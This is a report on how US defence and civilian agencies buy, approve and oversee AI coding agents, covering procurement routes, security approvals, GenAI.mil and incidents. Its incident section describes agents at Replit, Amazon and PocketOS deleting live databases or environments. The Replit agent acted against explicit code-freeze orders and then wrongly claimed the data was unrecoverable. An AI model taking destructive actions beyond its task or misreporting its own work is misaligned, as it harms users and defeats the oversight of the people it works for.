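# AI coding agents in government and defence contracts: procurement, access control and accountability

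## What are coding agents, and how does government software get bought and approved?

A coding agent is an AI system that does software work in many steps. It takes a goal in ordinary language, reads the project's files, plans, runs commands, tests the result, and proposes or applies changes to the code. Governments and their contractors now use these agents on public systems, including military ones. The United States has the fullest public record, most of it from the Department of Defense (the Pentagon). The department's current leadership calls it the Department of War, so the titles of its documents use either "DoD" or "DoW".

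A coding agent is built around a large language model, which by itself only produces text. Ordinary software around the model gives it tools to read files, edit them and run commands. The result of each tool's work goes back to the model, which then produces the next step. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for one commercial agent, describes three phases (gather context, act, verify) that repeat until the task ends. Asked to fix failing tests, Claude Code might run the test suite, read the errors, find and read the relevant source files, edit them and run the tests again. The developer does not have to name the files or the commands. *Navigating the AI Autonomy Continuum*, on the Pentagon's software guidance site Code.mil, similarly describes an agent that observes, plans and acts in pursuit of a goal.

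Code completion is narrower than agentic coding. The tool suggests the next few lines as the developer types, and the developer accepts or ignores them. In February 2026 the Pentagon called for commercial coding tools of both kinds. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Seeks AI-Enabled Coding Tools*, the first was assistance inside a code editor (completion, chat and AI-driven review). The second was "agentic coding" at the command line, where a tool can write, test, debug, restructure and deploy code over many steps under human oversight.

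Readers can't reliably tell which kind a tool is from the window it runs in, though. According to Anthropic's *Overview*, Claude Code is available in the terminal, the editor, a desktop app and the browser. Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance* notes that an editor can run an agent in the background while the developer does something else, and that such work needs the same review arrangements as an agent with no person nearby. The practical difference is whether the tool executes commands itself and whether anyone is watching when it does. A developer can reject a bad suggestion before it changes anything, whereas a bad command takes effect when it runs. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a developer can undo the edit, but Anthropic warns that this does not work for actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments.

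A coding agent normally runs commands with the access of the user or automated system that started it. Claude Code, for example, can run any command that its user could run from the same terminal. If a developer's session can reach a live database, so can the agent, unless a permission rule or some other barrier prevents it. The logs of the systems an agent connects to may show only which account was used, not whether a person or an agent issued the command.

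Code.mil's answer is to log every action and attribute it to the human who triggered the agent. The log identifies that person but doesn't show whether they knew what the agent was about to do. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a project at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that would let access systems tell agents from people and link each agent to the user who delegated authority to it. Software development and deployment is one of the project's three candidate uses. Among other open questions, they asked industry how to apply least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task needs, when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need to take. NIST has since published a summary of the comments and, according to its *Software and SI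 Agent Identity and Authorization*, is still taking feedback.

### Three routes into public work

An agency can buy an agent for its own developers, which is what the February 2026 call set out to do. It then has a contract with the vendor or a reseller, and can specify in that contract what it wants to see and keep. DoW's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since September, sets minimum terms for the Pentagon. Any AI service that the department's components use to develop its own software must come with a contractual guarantee that nobody will use government data or prompts to train outside models, and designated officials must be able to audit and monitor the service's use. Contracts for subscription software "should", rather than must, also cover data export, incident reporting and help with leaving the service. An agency that buys an agent this way can find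 out who used it and on what, provided the agency collects the logs. The agency normally rents the model and gets no rights in it.

A contractor can also use an agent to write software that it delivers to the government. The agent's vendor then has its contract with the contractor, and the government's rights apply mainly to the delivered code. Unlimited rights, which let the government use, change and release the code for any purpose, are the first choice under the DoW instruction. The second choice is government purpose rights, which limit outside use to government work. Contracts must also provide access to performance metrics and supporting data from contractors' and subcontractors' environments, and software teams must record which models and versions they used to generate or test code. An agent's prompts, permission settings and command history might count as supporting data, but the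 instruction does not list them. A government office that wants to know how an agent produced code, and what access the agent had, would be wise to require that information in the contract.

The least visible way for an agency to acquire a coding agent is through a platform it already rents. The agency pays for a code repository or a cloud service, and the vendor later adds an agent to it, perhaps without a new purchase or security decision. In its cybersecurity guide for AI systems, DoD (2025) advises that adding a model to an approved system will typically not require a new authorization, though security staff must still check the model and the official responsible for the system makes the final decision. That advice concerns models, but an update may also change what the system can do. Code.mil's *Fundamentals for Designing an AI-Augmented Tool Chain* distinguishes passive tools, which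 suggest code, from active ones, which take actions, and an update can turn a passive tool into an active one. The DoD guide calls for a new authorization when the risk changes, but somebody has to notice the change first. The agency also has only the rights it negotiated earlier, perhaps before anyone had agents in mind.

The routes can overlap. A contractor's staff may well work on a platform the government rents, using an agent that the platform's vendor bought from another company.

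### The people in the chain

Several people and companies stand between an agent and the public system it changes, and they do not share an employer.

| Role | Works for | Part in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Program manager | Government | Runs the program: what to build, by when, at what cost |
| Contracting officer | Government | Signs the contract and has the authority to change it |
| Contracting officer's representative | Government | Monitors the contractor's technical work; cannot change the contract |
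| Authorizing official | Government | Accepts the security risk of running a system |
| Prime contractor | Private company | Holds the contract with the government and answers for its subcontractors |
| Subcontractor | Private company | Does part of the work under a contract with the prime contractor |
| Vendor | Private company | Makes or sells the AI model or coding tool |
| Cloud host | Private company | Runs the computers that hold the tool, the code or both |

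A single purchase can involve several government offices. For the February 2026 call, an Army contracting office at Aberdeen Proving Ground acted on behalf of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, according to the notice in Tradewinds' *AI-Enabled Software Development Coding Capabilities* (2026). On the private side, some companies both provide cloud hosting and sell coding tools.

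The gaps between these roles matter more once a coding agent is in use. The contracting officer's representative is often the government employee closest to a contractor's daily practice, but cannot add a contract term about agents. A subcontractor has no contract with the government, so a government order to switch off a tool ordinarily has to go through the prime contractor. DoD states explicitly that the authorizing official, who approves the system to run, is not responsible for how well the model performs, though performance figures should inform the official's decision.

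On teams that mix government staff and contractors, Code.mil places accountability with contracting officers, their representatives, program managers and government technical leads, not with the individual contractor developer. It recommends that the authority to approve AI-generated work rest with the same officials. This is guidance, and DoD's *Software Engineering for Continuous Delivery of Warfighting Capability* (2025) explains that guidance offers recommendations while policy is mandatory. The September instruction is the binding text, and under it developers and development teams "remain fully accountable" for code they generate with AI.

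### Buying: standard rules and other transactions

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), and the Pentagon adds its own supplement. Both provide standard clauses on matters such as audits, data rights and termination, so contracting officers do not have to write their own. Both are changing. According to Hogan Lovells' *FAR Council releases multiple RFO proposed rules*, the council that maintains the FAR issued interim replacements for every part of it in 2025. In June 2026 the White House budget office, OMB (2026), announced the first of three sets of formal proposed rules. Pentagon contracting officers have used a revised Part 1 since February 2026, under DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 1*. A contract signed this year may therefore use wording that will change again.

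The Pentagon can also use an "other transaction", an agreement outside most of those rules. Congress gave it this power largely to attract companies that would not put up with ordinary federal contracting. Under the DoW instruction, the preferred process for acquiring software is the "software acquisition pathway", which is meant for fast and repeated delivery. Its default ways of soliciting bids are now other transactions and commercial solutions openings, in which an agency describes a problem and companies offer commercial products to solve it.

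An other transaction saves time, but the government's negotiators cannot count on the standard clauses and must write in the protections they want. The instruction calls for "sufficient" intellectual property and data rights to operate, modify and secure the software over the long term. What counts as sufficient is negotiated in each deal, so it depends on how well the government's negotiators understand what an agent does.

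### Approving: from data labels to a running system

Security approval starts with the data. Controlled unclassified information is government information that is not secret but that a law or policy requires agencies to protect. Source code often qualifies. Under the instruction, software with a specific military or space application counts from the start as controlled technical information, which is one kind of controlled unclassified information. A coding agent on such a project may therefore be handling controlled information from the first file it opens.

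The Pentagon grades cloud services by the data they may hold. Akamai's *What Is IL5* lists four impact levels: IL2 for information cleared for public release, IL4 for controlled unclassified information, IL5 for controlled information and national security systems, and IL6 for classified information up to Secret. The controlled information at IL5 needs more protection than IL4 gives, according to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 5 (IL5)*. Under Code.mil's guidance, a team that develops at IL2 and deploys to IL5 faces IL5 constraints on what it produces.

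A commercial cloud service then needs approval from three different bodies before it can hold controlled Pentagon data:

1. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) assesses the service for the whole federal government. Its most demanding grade has been FedRAMP High. Any FedRAMP approval counts as IL2 at the Pentagon.
2. For IL4 and above, the Defense Information Systems Agency checks further, Pentagon-specific controls and issues a provisional authorization, which other Pentagon offices can reuse.
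3. The authorizing official of the organization that wants to use the service issues an authorization to operate, the formal acceptance of the risk of running that system for that purpose.

The February 2026 call required products, or the infrastructure under them, to hold or be able to reach both FedRAMP High and a provisional authorization at IL5, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants AI-enabled coding tools for 'tens of thousands' of users*. Neither is an authorization to operate. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* says that far too many people, inside and outside government, took a "FedRAMP authorization" for a blanket acceptance of risk across all agencies. FedRAMP now uses the term "certification" and has replaced Low, Moderate and High with Classes A to D. Class D corresponds to the old High, according to the consultancy Elevate Consult.

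FedRAMP is changing its certification process along with the names, and the timing is awkward for vendors of coding agents. In *Propelling Change* (2026), FedRAMP gave summer opening dates for Classes A, B and C on the new path, but promised only news of a pilot for Class D. The old path closes to new applications on June 11, 2027.

An authorization to operate covers a system inside a defined boundary. According to DoD, the infrastructure a model runs on needs an authorization but the model itself doesn't, and the security evidence about the model goes into that system's file. The same holds for systems that a contractor operates for the Pentagon. AI-generated code, the files that set an agent's behaviour and any automated steps the agent performs must also fit inside the boundary, or the team has to update the authorization. MeriTalk's *DOD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct*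 reported that in 2025 the Pentagon replaced the framework behind these decisions. The chart in DoD's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct* still includes an "Authorize" step.

A build-and-deploy pipeline, which engineers call CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous deployment), automatically builds, tests, scans and installs the program each time the code changes. Developers usually submit changes to it as merge requests, which wait for approval. An agent can work on a developer's machine and send changes into the pipeline, or it can run inside the pipeline, where an event such as a failed test starts it with nobody present. Anyone who controls a pipeline can alter what reaches the live system, so the DoW instruction has Pentagon components treat pipelines as critical infrastructure.

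A software bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of the components in a piece of software. An agency can use it to find every system that contains a faulty library. The inventory should include any library a coding agent adds, but it need not change when an agent rewrites a function, so the instruction's separate record of AI models is useful.

Coding agents strain these arrangements in four ways. They make oversight harder, because approvals depend on people reading what they approve, and Code.mil expects human review capacity to become the constraint as agents produce more while developers are away. They complicate data handling, because an agent has to read code to work on it, so controlled code goes wherever the model runs. They can also make an agency dependent on a vendor, since an agency that has taken one tool through three layers of approval has good reason to keep it,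 even after the vendor changes the price or terms. Finally, they make accountability harder to establish. When an agent makes a damaging change with a subcontractor's credentials, inside a rented platform that a government official authorized, the log may show one person's account, and that person may not have seen the command before it ran.

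## Which coding tools have defence agencies bought, and by what route?

The Pentagon has bought access to most of the leading American AI models, but no department-wide purchase of a coding agent is publicly known. Its one public attempt to buy coding agents was the February 2026 call for editor-based and command-line tools, which it cancelled after 60 days. Its general AI purchases since mid-2025 have mainly supplied chat tools. Some of those purchases might also include coding agents, but the announcements are too vague to tell.

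### The cancelled call

According to DefenseScoop, officials wrote in call for solutions CDAO_26-01 that the Pentagon's developers lacked standard access to AI coding tools "that are commonplace in the commercial sector". The officials wanted tools for tens of thousands of people working on desktops, on virtual desktops and in web-based environments.

The Pentagon asked for FedRAMP High and IL5 approval. Besides ordinary online subscriptions, it also wanted the option of running the tools in clouds it managed itself, on its own premises and on "air-gapped" networks, which have no outside connection. Air-gapped networks make coding agents harder to use because most commercial agents send each step to a model on the vendor's or a cloud host's computers. On a disconnected network, somebody has to install the model locally, find the hardware to run it, and carry in every update.

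Officials also asked for built-in marking of AI-generated code, which would help a reviewer or investigator identify which parts of a program a model wrote. They also required central administration and usage metrics, according to Govly's *Solicitation for AI-Enabled Software Development Coding Tools and Platforms* (2026), a repost of the official notice. Usage metrics would have shown the Pentagon how many of its developers used the tools, but not necessarily the commands an agent ran, which matter more after an accident.

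Companies had 15 days to respond. MeriTalk described a three-phase process, starting with a short brief due by March 6. Selected companies would then give a pitch and perhaps a demonstration, though the government could skip this phase. The third phase was a detailed proposal. The Army contracting office amended the call once, two days before the deadline, to add a statement about the government's use of AI in reviewing proposals and to clarify the font size rule.

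On April 20 the office cancelled the call "in its entirety, effective immediately", without giving a reason. It reminded companies that the government did not owe them the cost of preparing submissions, and suggested they keep watching the federal contracts site.

Plausible explanations are that no product could meet both the security and the deployment requirements, that the money went elsewhere, or that officials decided to get coding tools through an agreement they already had or were about to sign. The last explanation fits the dates, since the Pentagon announced agreements with seven AI companies eleven days later, but nothing published connects the two events. No successor call has surfaced, but a purchase is still possible because an order under an existing agreement may not get its own public notice.

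### What the general AI purchases include

The Pentagon's larger AI purchases cover far more people than its developers, and their contents are clearest for the unclassified chat tools.

| Purchase | Date | Where the tools run | Coding agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts with Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI | July 2025 | Not specified | Possible, but not announced |
| Gemini for Government on GenAI.mil | December 2025 | Unclassified networks, IL5 | Chat and custom assistants; no coding agent identified |
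| Agreements with seven companies | May 2026 | Classified networks, IL6 and IL7 | Unclear |
| ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government on GenAI.mil | August 2026 | Unclassified networks, IL5 | None among the announced features |

The four contracts of July 2025 were worth up to $200 million each. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reports that they were for developing "agentic AI workflows" for national security missions. "Agentic" can describe any AI system that works through a task in steps, not only coding agents. The Pentagon did not name the missions, but it had earlier expressed interest in intelligence analysis, campaigning, logistics and data collection, so software development may have been a minor part of the work or no part at all.

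GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's internal portal for commercial AI. It opened on December 9, 2025 with Google's Gemini for Government, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), and troops, civilian staff and contractors can use it. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in April that all the main services had adopted it as their preferred enterprise system. Anthropic's Claude was due to join the portal, but a dispute over terms of use kept it out.

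GenAI.mil's user numbers have grown quickly. The Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* reported one million unique users in February, after two months. Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, put the total at almost 1.7 million by the start of July. The latest figure, from September, is more than 2 million users in a single week, reported by Graham (2026) in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. The February and September counts measure different things, because the first includes anyone who had ever logged on. Neither count shows how many people write software with the portal.

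The nearest thing to a coding tool on GenAI.mil is Agent Designer, a Gemini feature that lets staff build their own AI assistants. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* says it needs "absolutely no coding experience" and gives after-action reports and apps for analysing financial data as examples of what staff can make with it. TechRadar reported that staff built more than 103,000 of these agents in under five weeks and called the trend "vibe coding", a term for making software by describing it in ordinary language. The agents together ran about 25,000 sessions a day, or roughly one session per agent every four days, so many of them evidently got little use.

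Agent Designer is a tool for office staff. The assistants it produces are not coding agents in this report's sense, because their announced uses do not involve editing a code repository, running its tests or submitting merge requests. But a comptroller's financial app is still software, and its author may never have worked with a software team's review process.

ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government joined the portal in August 2026. The Department of War says ChatGPT Mil's main features are "chat, files, projects, and custom GPTs", and expects people to use it for document-heavy work such as planning, policy and logistics. (A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT with standing instructions for a particular job.) DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* reports that the announced features of Grok for Government include a choice of reasoning modes, customizable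 workspaces, persistent projects and reusable "playbooks".

Developers can ask any of these chatbots for code and paste it into a project. The Pentagon has promised more ChatGPT Mil features, so a coding agent could still be added to the portal as an update, without a call for solutions.

The Pentagon's May 2026 agreements are the hardest to classify. SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026) noted that it was unclear which products they included. The agreements cover Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and the startup Reflection AI, and they concern systems at IL6 and IL7, a further grade for classified information. Several of these companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, sell coding agents to ordinary customers, and SiliconANGLE added that SpaceX might soon acquire Composer, a series of coding models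 from Cursor. The Pentagon may therefore already have coding agents on its classified networks, but these agreements alone are not evidence that it does.

### Smaller purchases in the services and civilian agencies

Some developers in the armed services use AI to write code, but it is hard to find out which products they use or who paid for them. Kessel Run, an Air Force software factory (a government organization that builds software in-house), gave a two-day course in June 2026 to about 30 airmen and civilians in leadership and functional posts, some with little or no experience of AI tools. They built applications from scratch and deployed them live. According to Blumenstein's *Kessel Run goes hands on with AI to speed software delivery*, an instructor estimated that such an app would have taken four to six months to build two or three years earlier. That estimate is an impression from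 a training exercise, and an operational system would also need security approval and testing.

Kessel Run's managers also had a procurement reason for the course. Jennifer McBee, the deputy division chief, wants staff to be able to challenge a vendor who quotes four months for a job that AI might finish in a day. This seems a sensible use of the training, provided that staff consider what work the vendor's four months cover.

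The Air Force Sustainment Center maintains a large stock of older software. Kurt Jarvis, the chief technology officer of its software directorate, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Air Force Software Official* that AI should help developers find and reuse decades of trusted code. His approach relies on retrieval, in which software searches the existing code for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the developer's request. An organization could build much of this itself around a general-purpose model, so the purchase might never be recorded as a coding tool.

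Licences are also hard to trace from outside because offices often buy them through larger agreements. DoW tells Pentagon components to look first to the department's existing enterprise agreements, and to coordinate with the services or the chief information officer to avoid duplicate purchases. A team that wants 50 seats of a coding tool may therefore add them to a much bigger software order. The public can't list the Pentagon's coding tools, but the department will be able to if its components keep the automated inventory they are now required to keep, which covers every software licence and subscription and records its cost, use and contract number.

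Civilian agencies have a similar shortcut. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, arranges discounts with technology companies through a program called OneGov. In August 2025 it reached a deal with OpenAI that cut the price of ChatGPT for federal agencies, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT set to join Pentagon’s GenAI.mil platform*. The reported deal covered access to ChatGPT, not specifically a coding agent.

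An agency may also be able to use a coding agent through an existing cloud contract, without a new purchase. In June 2026 Amazon announced that OpenAI's Codex models, which are made for coding, were available on Bedrock, its service for renting AI models. Around the same time, GPT-5.4 became available to federal users through Bedrock and Amazon's government cloud. The reported government offering did not include Codex, so an agency would have to check whether its cloud contract and security approval covered the coding models.

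A discount on access may also be a poor guide to the eventual bill. Companies often charge for AI models by the token, a small unit of text, and coding agents use many tokens because they call the model at every step. Digital Watch quoted a prediction that the Pentagon would use more tokens as it adopted more capable models.

### From an open call to production

CDAO_26-01 came under the Army Open Solicitation, an invitation to industry that the Army first issued in May 2025. The solicitation has no closing date, and the Army attaches separate calls to it as needs arise. According to the U.S. Army's *Army Open Solicitation*, Brigadier General RJ Mikesh Jr., whose office was the first to use the solicitation, expected it to become the default for most of that office's work.

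The solicitation draws on several legal powers, which HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists. One lets the Pentagon seek innovative commercial products through a commercial solutions opening. Another lets it sign other transactions for prototypes. The first is a way of choosing a company and the second is a kind of agreement to sign with it, and agencies often use them together:

1. The agency issues a call for solutions.
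2. Companies send short briefs. Officials invite the most promising to pitch or to submit a full proposal.
3. The agency signs a prototype agreement with one or more of them and tries out the product.
4. If the prototype succeeds, the agency can give the same company a production agreement without holding another competition.

According to the Defense Acquisition University, which trains the Pentagon's buying staff, a "prototype" can be a pilot or a novel application of commercial technology for defence purposes. A trial of an existing coding agent with a few hundred military developers could therefore qualify. The follow-on award can be a second other transaction or a standard contract. The law requires that the original selection was competitive, so an agency can't use a prototype to avoid competition altogether.

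The Pentagon made this route the default for much of its software in stages. A memo from the Defense Secretary first directed its use on March 6, 2025, according to MITRE's *Acquiring Commercial Solutions*. Programs already under way were to switch only when a contract came up for competition or its period of performance ended (Defense Acquisition University, 2025). Paragraph 3.8 of the September 2026 instruction then made the default part of standing policy, but only for programs on the software acquisition pathway. An office that only wants licences for a coding tool should still start with the enterprise agreements.

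### What the faster route costs

The quick process may save less time than it appears to. CDAO_26-01 used it and delivered no tool. ChatGPT Mil came out of a 2025 partnership and needed no new competition, but it still took about six months. Work on a version for controlled information began in February 2026, and in June an OpenAI official expected it in early July, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). It arrived in August. These are only two cases, but they suggest that preparing a product for military networks can take longer than choosing it. A coding agent could well take even longer, because security staff have to consider what it can do as well as what it can read.

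The loss of public information is harder to measure. Outsiders cannot tell from the announcements what the Pentagon bought in July 2025 or May 2026, but secrecy would have hidden some of that under any type of contract. Other transactions do close off one useful source, the Government Accountability Office's published decisions on complaints from losing bidders. The office generally does not review the award of an other transaction, although it will consider whether the agency was entitled to use one.

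Losing the standard clauses matters less for commercial software than for a custom-built system, because even under the ordinary rules agencies usually take commercial software on much the same licence terms as other customers, with some changes to comply with federal law. In an other transaction agreement, a well-prepared negotiator can ask for terms that a standard licence is unlikely to offer, such as command logs, notice before the vendor changes the model, and a ceiling on token charges. Without that preparation, the agency may end up with less protection than the standard clauses would have given.

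The September instruction sets minimum terms, including the ban on training outside models with government data, but it does not apply to software developed with early research or prototype funds until that software moves into acquisition or operational use. A trial of a commercial coding agent might be exempt, depending on how the agency pays for it and whether adapting a finished product counts as developing software. Agencies would be safer writing the minimum terms into the prototype agreement anyway.

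A production award can follow a prototype without a new competition, so an agency has the most bargaining power before the prototype begins, while rival companies are still in the contest. Once a few hundred developers have used one agent for a year, the vendor knows that switching would be inconvenient. Agencies should therefore settle the production price, the logs and the terms for leaving before the trial starts. For tools on unclassified networks, they could also publish the product's name and number of users at that point with very little effort.

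## What has gone wrong when coding agents had privileged access?

Coding agents deleted two companies' live databases in 2025 and 2026, and press reports link another agent to an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. None of the three incidents involved a government system, but in each one the agent had more access than its task required. In February 2025, two employees of a US government contractor did more damage to federal databases without using a coding agent, and an agent with their access could have done the same.

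### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, spent nine days building an app on Replit, where users make software by describing it to an agent. The agent could change the app's database directly. At the time, Replit used a single database for previews, testing and live use, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. SaaStr concedes that this had never occurred to its team.

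Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when no changes are allowed, and had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. When some database queries returned no results, the agent ran commands that deleted the records of about 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze, so his existed only as instructions in the conversation.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered. As The Stack pointed out, Replit's introductory guide described a rollback feature that also reversed database changes. SaaStr attributes the error to the agent's lack of access to Replit's documentation. Lemkin got the data back, but heise online puts the lost work at around 100 hours.

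The user and the vendor largely agreed about the cause. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent in development had deleted live data and that this "should never be possible" (Fortune, 2025). Replit promised Lemkin compensation, began separating test and live databases automatically, and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change code. SaaStr doubts that this mode will enforce a code freeze.

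### Amazon, December 2025 to March 2026

Amazon disputes the press account of its December outage. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes a Financial Times report that relied on four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change a system that customers used. Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the environment, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The agent had the same permissions as its operator, and the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

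In a public statement, Amazon blamed "user error", meaning a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a manual change. The outage affected one service, a tool customers use to track their cloud spending, in one region, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The company has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Neither account explains how engineers restored the service.

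The two accounts are mostly compatible. A misconfigured role explains why Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it chose deletion as the fix. Amazon says Kiro requests authorization by default before it acts, so an engineer presumably either approved the deletion or had changed that setting. Both accounts call for some caution because Amazon sells Kiro and the newspaper's sources were anonymous. The Financial Times also reported a second outage, involving another Amazon coding tool. Amazon told GeekWire that this event happened in a part of the company outside AWS.

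Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, including a six-hour failure that kept customers from checking out. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an internal document prepared for a meeting originally named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents going back to the previous autumn or summer, but the reference was removed before the meeting. Amazon says that only one incident involved AI tools and that AI-written code caused none of them. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

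According to Fortune (2026), Amazon has also described the cause as "unrelated to AI" and said its systems had let an engineering team's mistake spread too far. On Amazon's account, the agent changed nothing itself, so limits on what it could edit would not have helped. Even a read-only agent may do harm if it misleads someone with privileged access.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. A coding agent deleted its live database on April 24, 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account. The agent was Cursor, a commercial coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of a system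 used for testing.

The agent ran into a credential mismatch. It found an API token, a kind of password for software, in a file unrelated to the task. It used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the live database and its backups, and deleting it took nine seconds.

PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, and Crane says nobody there knew it could also delete storage. The most recent surviving backup was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, rental companies had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware, so the lasting damage was smaller than it looked when Crane wrote, about 30 hours after the deletion.

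Crane blames both vendors. Crane says Cursor's advertised guardrails did not stop the agent, and faults Railway for issuing tokens with unlimited authority, deleting live data without asking for confirmation, and keeping backups on the same volume as the data. Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog that the deletion request carried a valid token, so Railway's system treated it like any other. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions for 48 hours so users could undo them, but deletions requested by software took effect at once. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to those too.

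PocketOS also contributed by storing a live token where the agent could read it and by having no recent backup with another provider. But if, as Crane says, Railway gave no warning of what the token could do, the company could hardly have judged the risk of storing it.

### Two employees and about 96 government databases

Opexus, a contractor in Washington, supplies software to more than 45 federal agencies and hosts data for some of them. Its products handle audits, investigations and requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the law that lets the public ask for government records. On February 18, 2025, Opexus fired the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, both engineers, after learning that they had previously been convicted of hacking. TechSpot reports that the company locked Sohaib out of its systems but forgot to lock out Muneeb.

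CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins* reports that, according to the indictment, Muneeb was back in the network five minutes after being fired and deleted about 96 databases within an hour. The Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man* gives the same number but says the deletions took several hours. An earlier investigation by the security firm Mandiant had counted just over 30, according to Bloomberg's reporting in Claims Journal's *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025).

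Two systems that agencies use to manage records went down, and Opexus's own investigation found that some data was permanently lost. Several agencies told people who had filed FOIA requests during a four-day period that their requests were lost. At the Export-Import Bank, the outage affected a month of requests. Muneeb also copied 1,805 files to a USB drive. Opexus says it helped customers restore data, but a year later the chairman of the Senate HELP Committee (2026) was still asking whether the company had recovered the deleted databases.

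Opexus has admitted it mishandled both the hiring and the firing. On the day of the firing, Sohaib emailed dozens of federal employees, claiming that everybody used the same username and password for the databases. The FBI later looked into that claim. The Justice Department announced charges against both brothers in December 2025. Muneeb pleaded guilty to computer fraud and wire fraud in April 2026, according to the Justice Department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, and has since tried to withdraw the plea. A jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud and other charges in May. As of July, the court had scheduled a sentencing hearing in the case for December 16.

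### Access failures and agent failures

The Opexus case helps to separate the ordinary risks of privileged access from the risks that agents add.

| | Replit | Kiro | PocketOS | Opexus (no agent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess access | Development work could reach live data | Engineer's role was broader than expected | Token for web addresses could delete storage | Fired engineer kept administrator access |
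| Second person's approval | Not required | Not required, according to the Financial Times | Not required | Apparently not required |
| Recovery | Rollback worked | Not described | Backups went with the data; Railway recovered it later | Some data permanently lost |
| Reason for the deletion | Agent reacted to empty query results | Agent set out to rebuild the environment | Agent tried to fix a credential mismatch | Employee wanted to harm the company |

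Excess access, missing approvals and weak backups were problems before coding agents existed, and Amazon has a point when it says that a person could have caused the same outage. An account that can't delete live data is safer whether a person or an agent uses it, so tighter permissions (discussed in a later section) would have helped in all four deletions.

Some defences against people don't work against agents, though. A better background check might have kept the Akhters out of Opexus, and locking both accounts before the meeting would probably have prevented the deletions. Neither measure would stop an agent from finishing an ordinary job in a destructive way for someone who is using it legitimately.

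The clearest problem specific to agents is that they misread goals. Lemkin wanted a working app and Crane wanted a routine task done, and neither had asked for a deletion. A new employee might make the same mistake, but most would stop after being told eleven times not to change anything. Crane's project also had written safety rules, and the agent's own instructions barred destructive commands that the user had not requested. Crane cites an earlier case from December 2025 in which an agent deleted files despite an order to stop, and a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a "critical bug". Written instructions evidently influence what agents do, but they don't reliably prevent forbidden actions.

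Agents mainly shorten the time before a deletion command is sent. An engineer who had to find a token, work out what it could do and then type a deletion request would have several chances to reconsider or ask a colleague. An agent can take all those steps in one run while its user is looking at something else. The speed of the deletion itself, nine seconds at PocketOS, probably matters less, because a command takes about as long whoever sends it. On the indictment's timing, Muneeb Akhter deleted a database roughly every 40 seconds.

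Agents also give unreliable accounts of what they have done. Replit's agent was wrong about whether the data could be recovered, and SaaStr says the false information nearly prevented the recovery. At PocketOS, Crane asked the agent for an explanation. The reply, which Crane calls a confession, contained a list of the rules the agent had broken and a statement that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A language model writes such an explanation afterwards, in response to the question and the conversation so far, so it may well be accurate, but it is not a record of why the model issued the command.

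People are unreliable witnesses too. Muneeb Akhter told Bloomberg that he did not recall any of it, then later pleaded guilty. Investigators should rely on system logs whether they are investigating a person or an agent. But a developer may also ask the agent for help during the emergency, when a wrong answer about backups can make the loss worse.

These incidents don't show how often agents cause damage, because nobody has published how many similar tasks they finish safely. Amazon told the Financial Times it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but this is hard to assess without figures for work done with and without them. Vendors have released newer models since April 2026. These may misread fewer goals, but an access token that can delete everything will still have that permission when a better model uses it.

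### Why government cases might stay hidden

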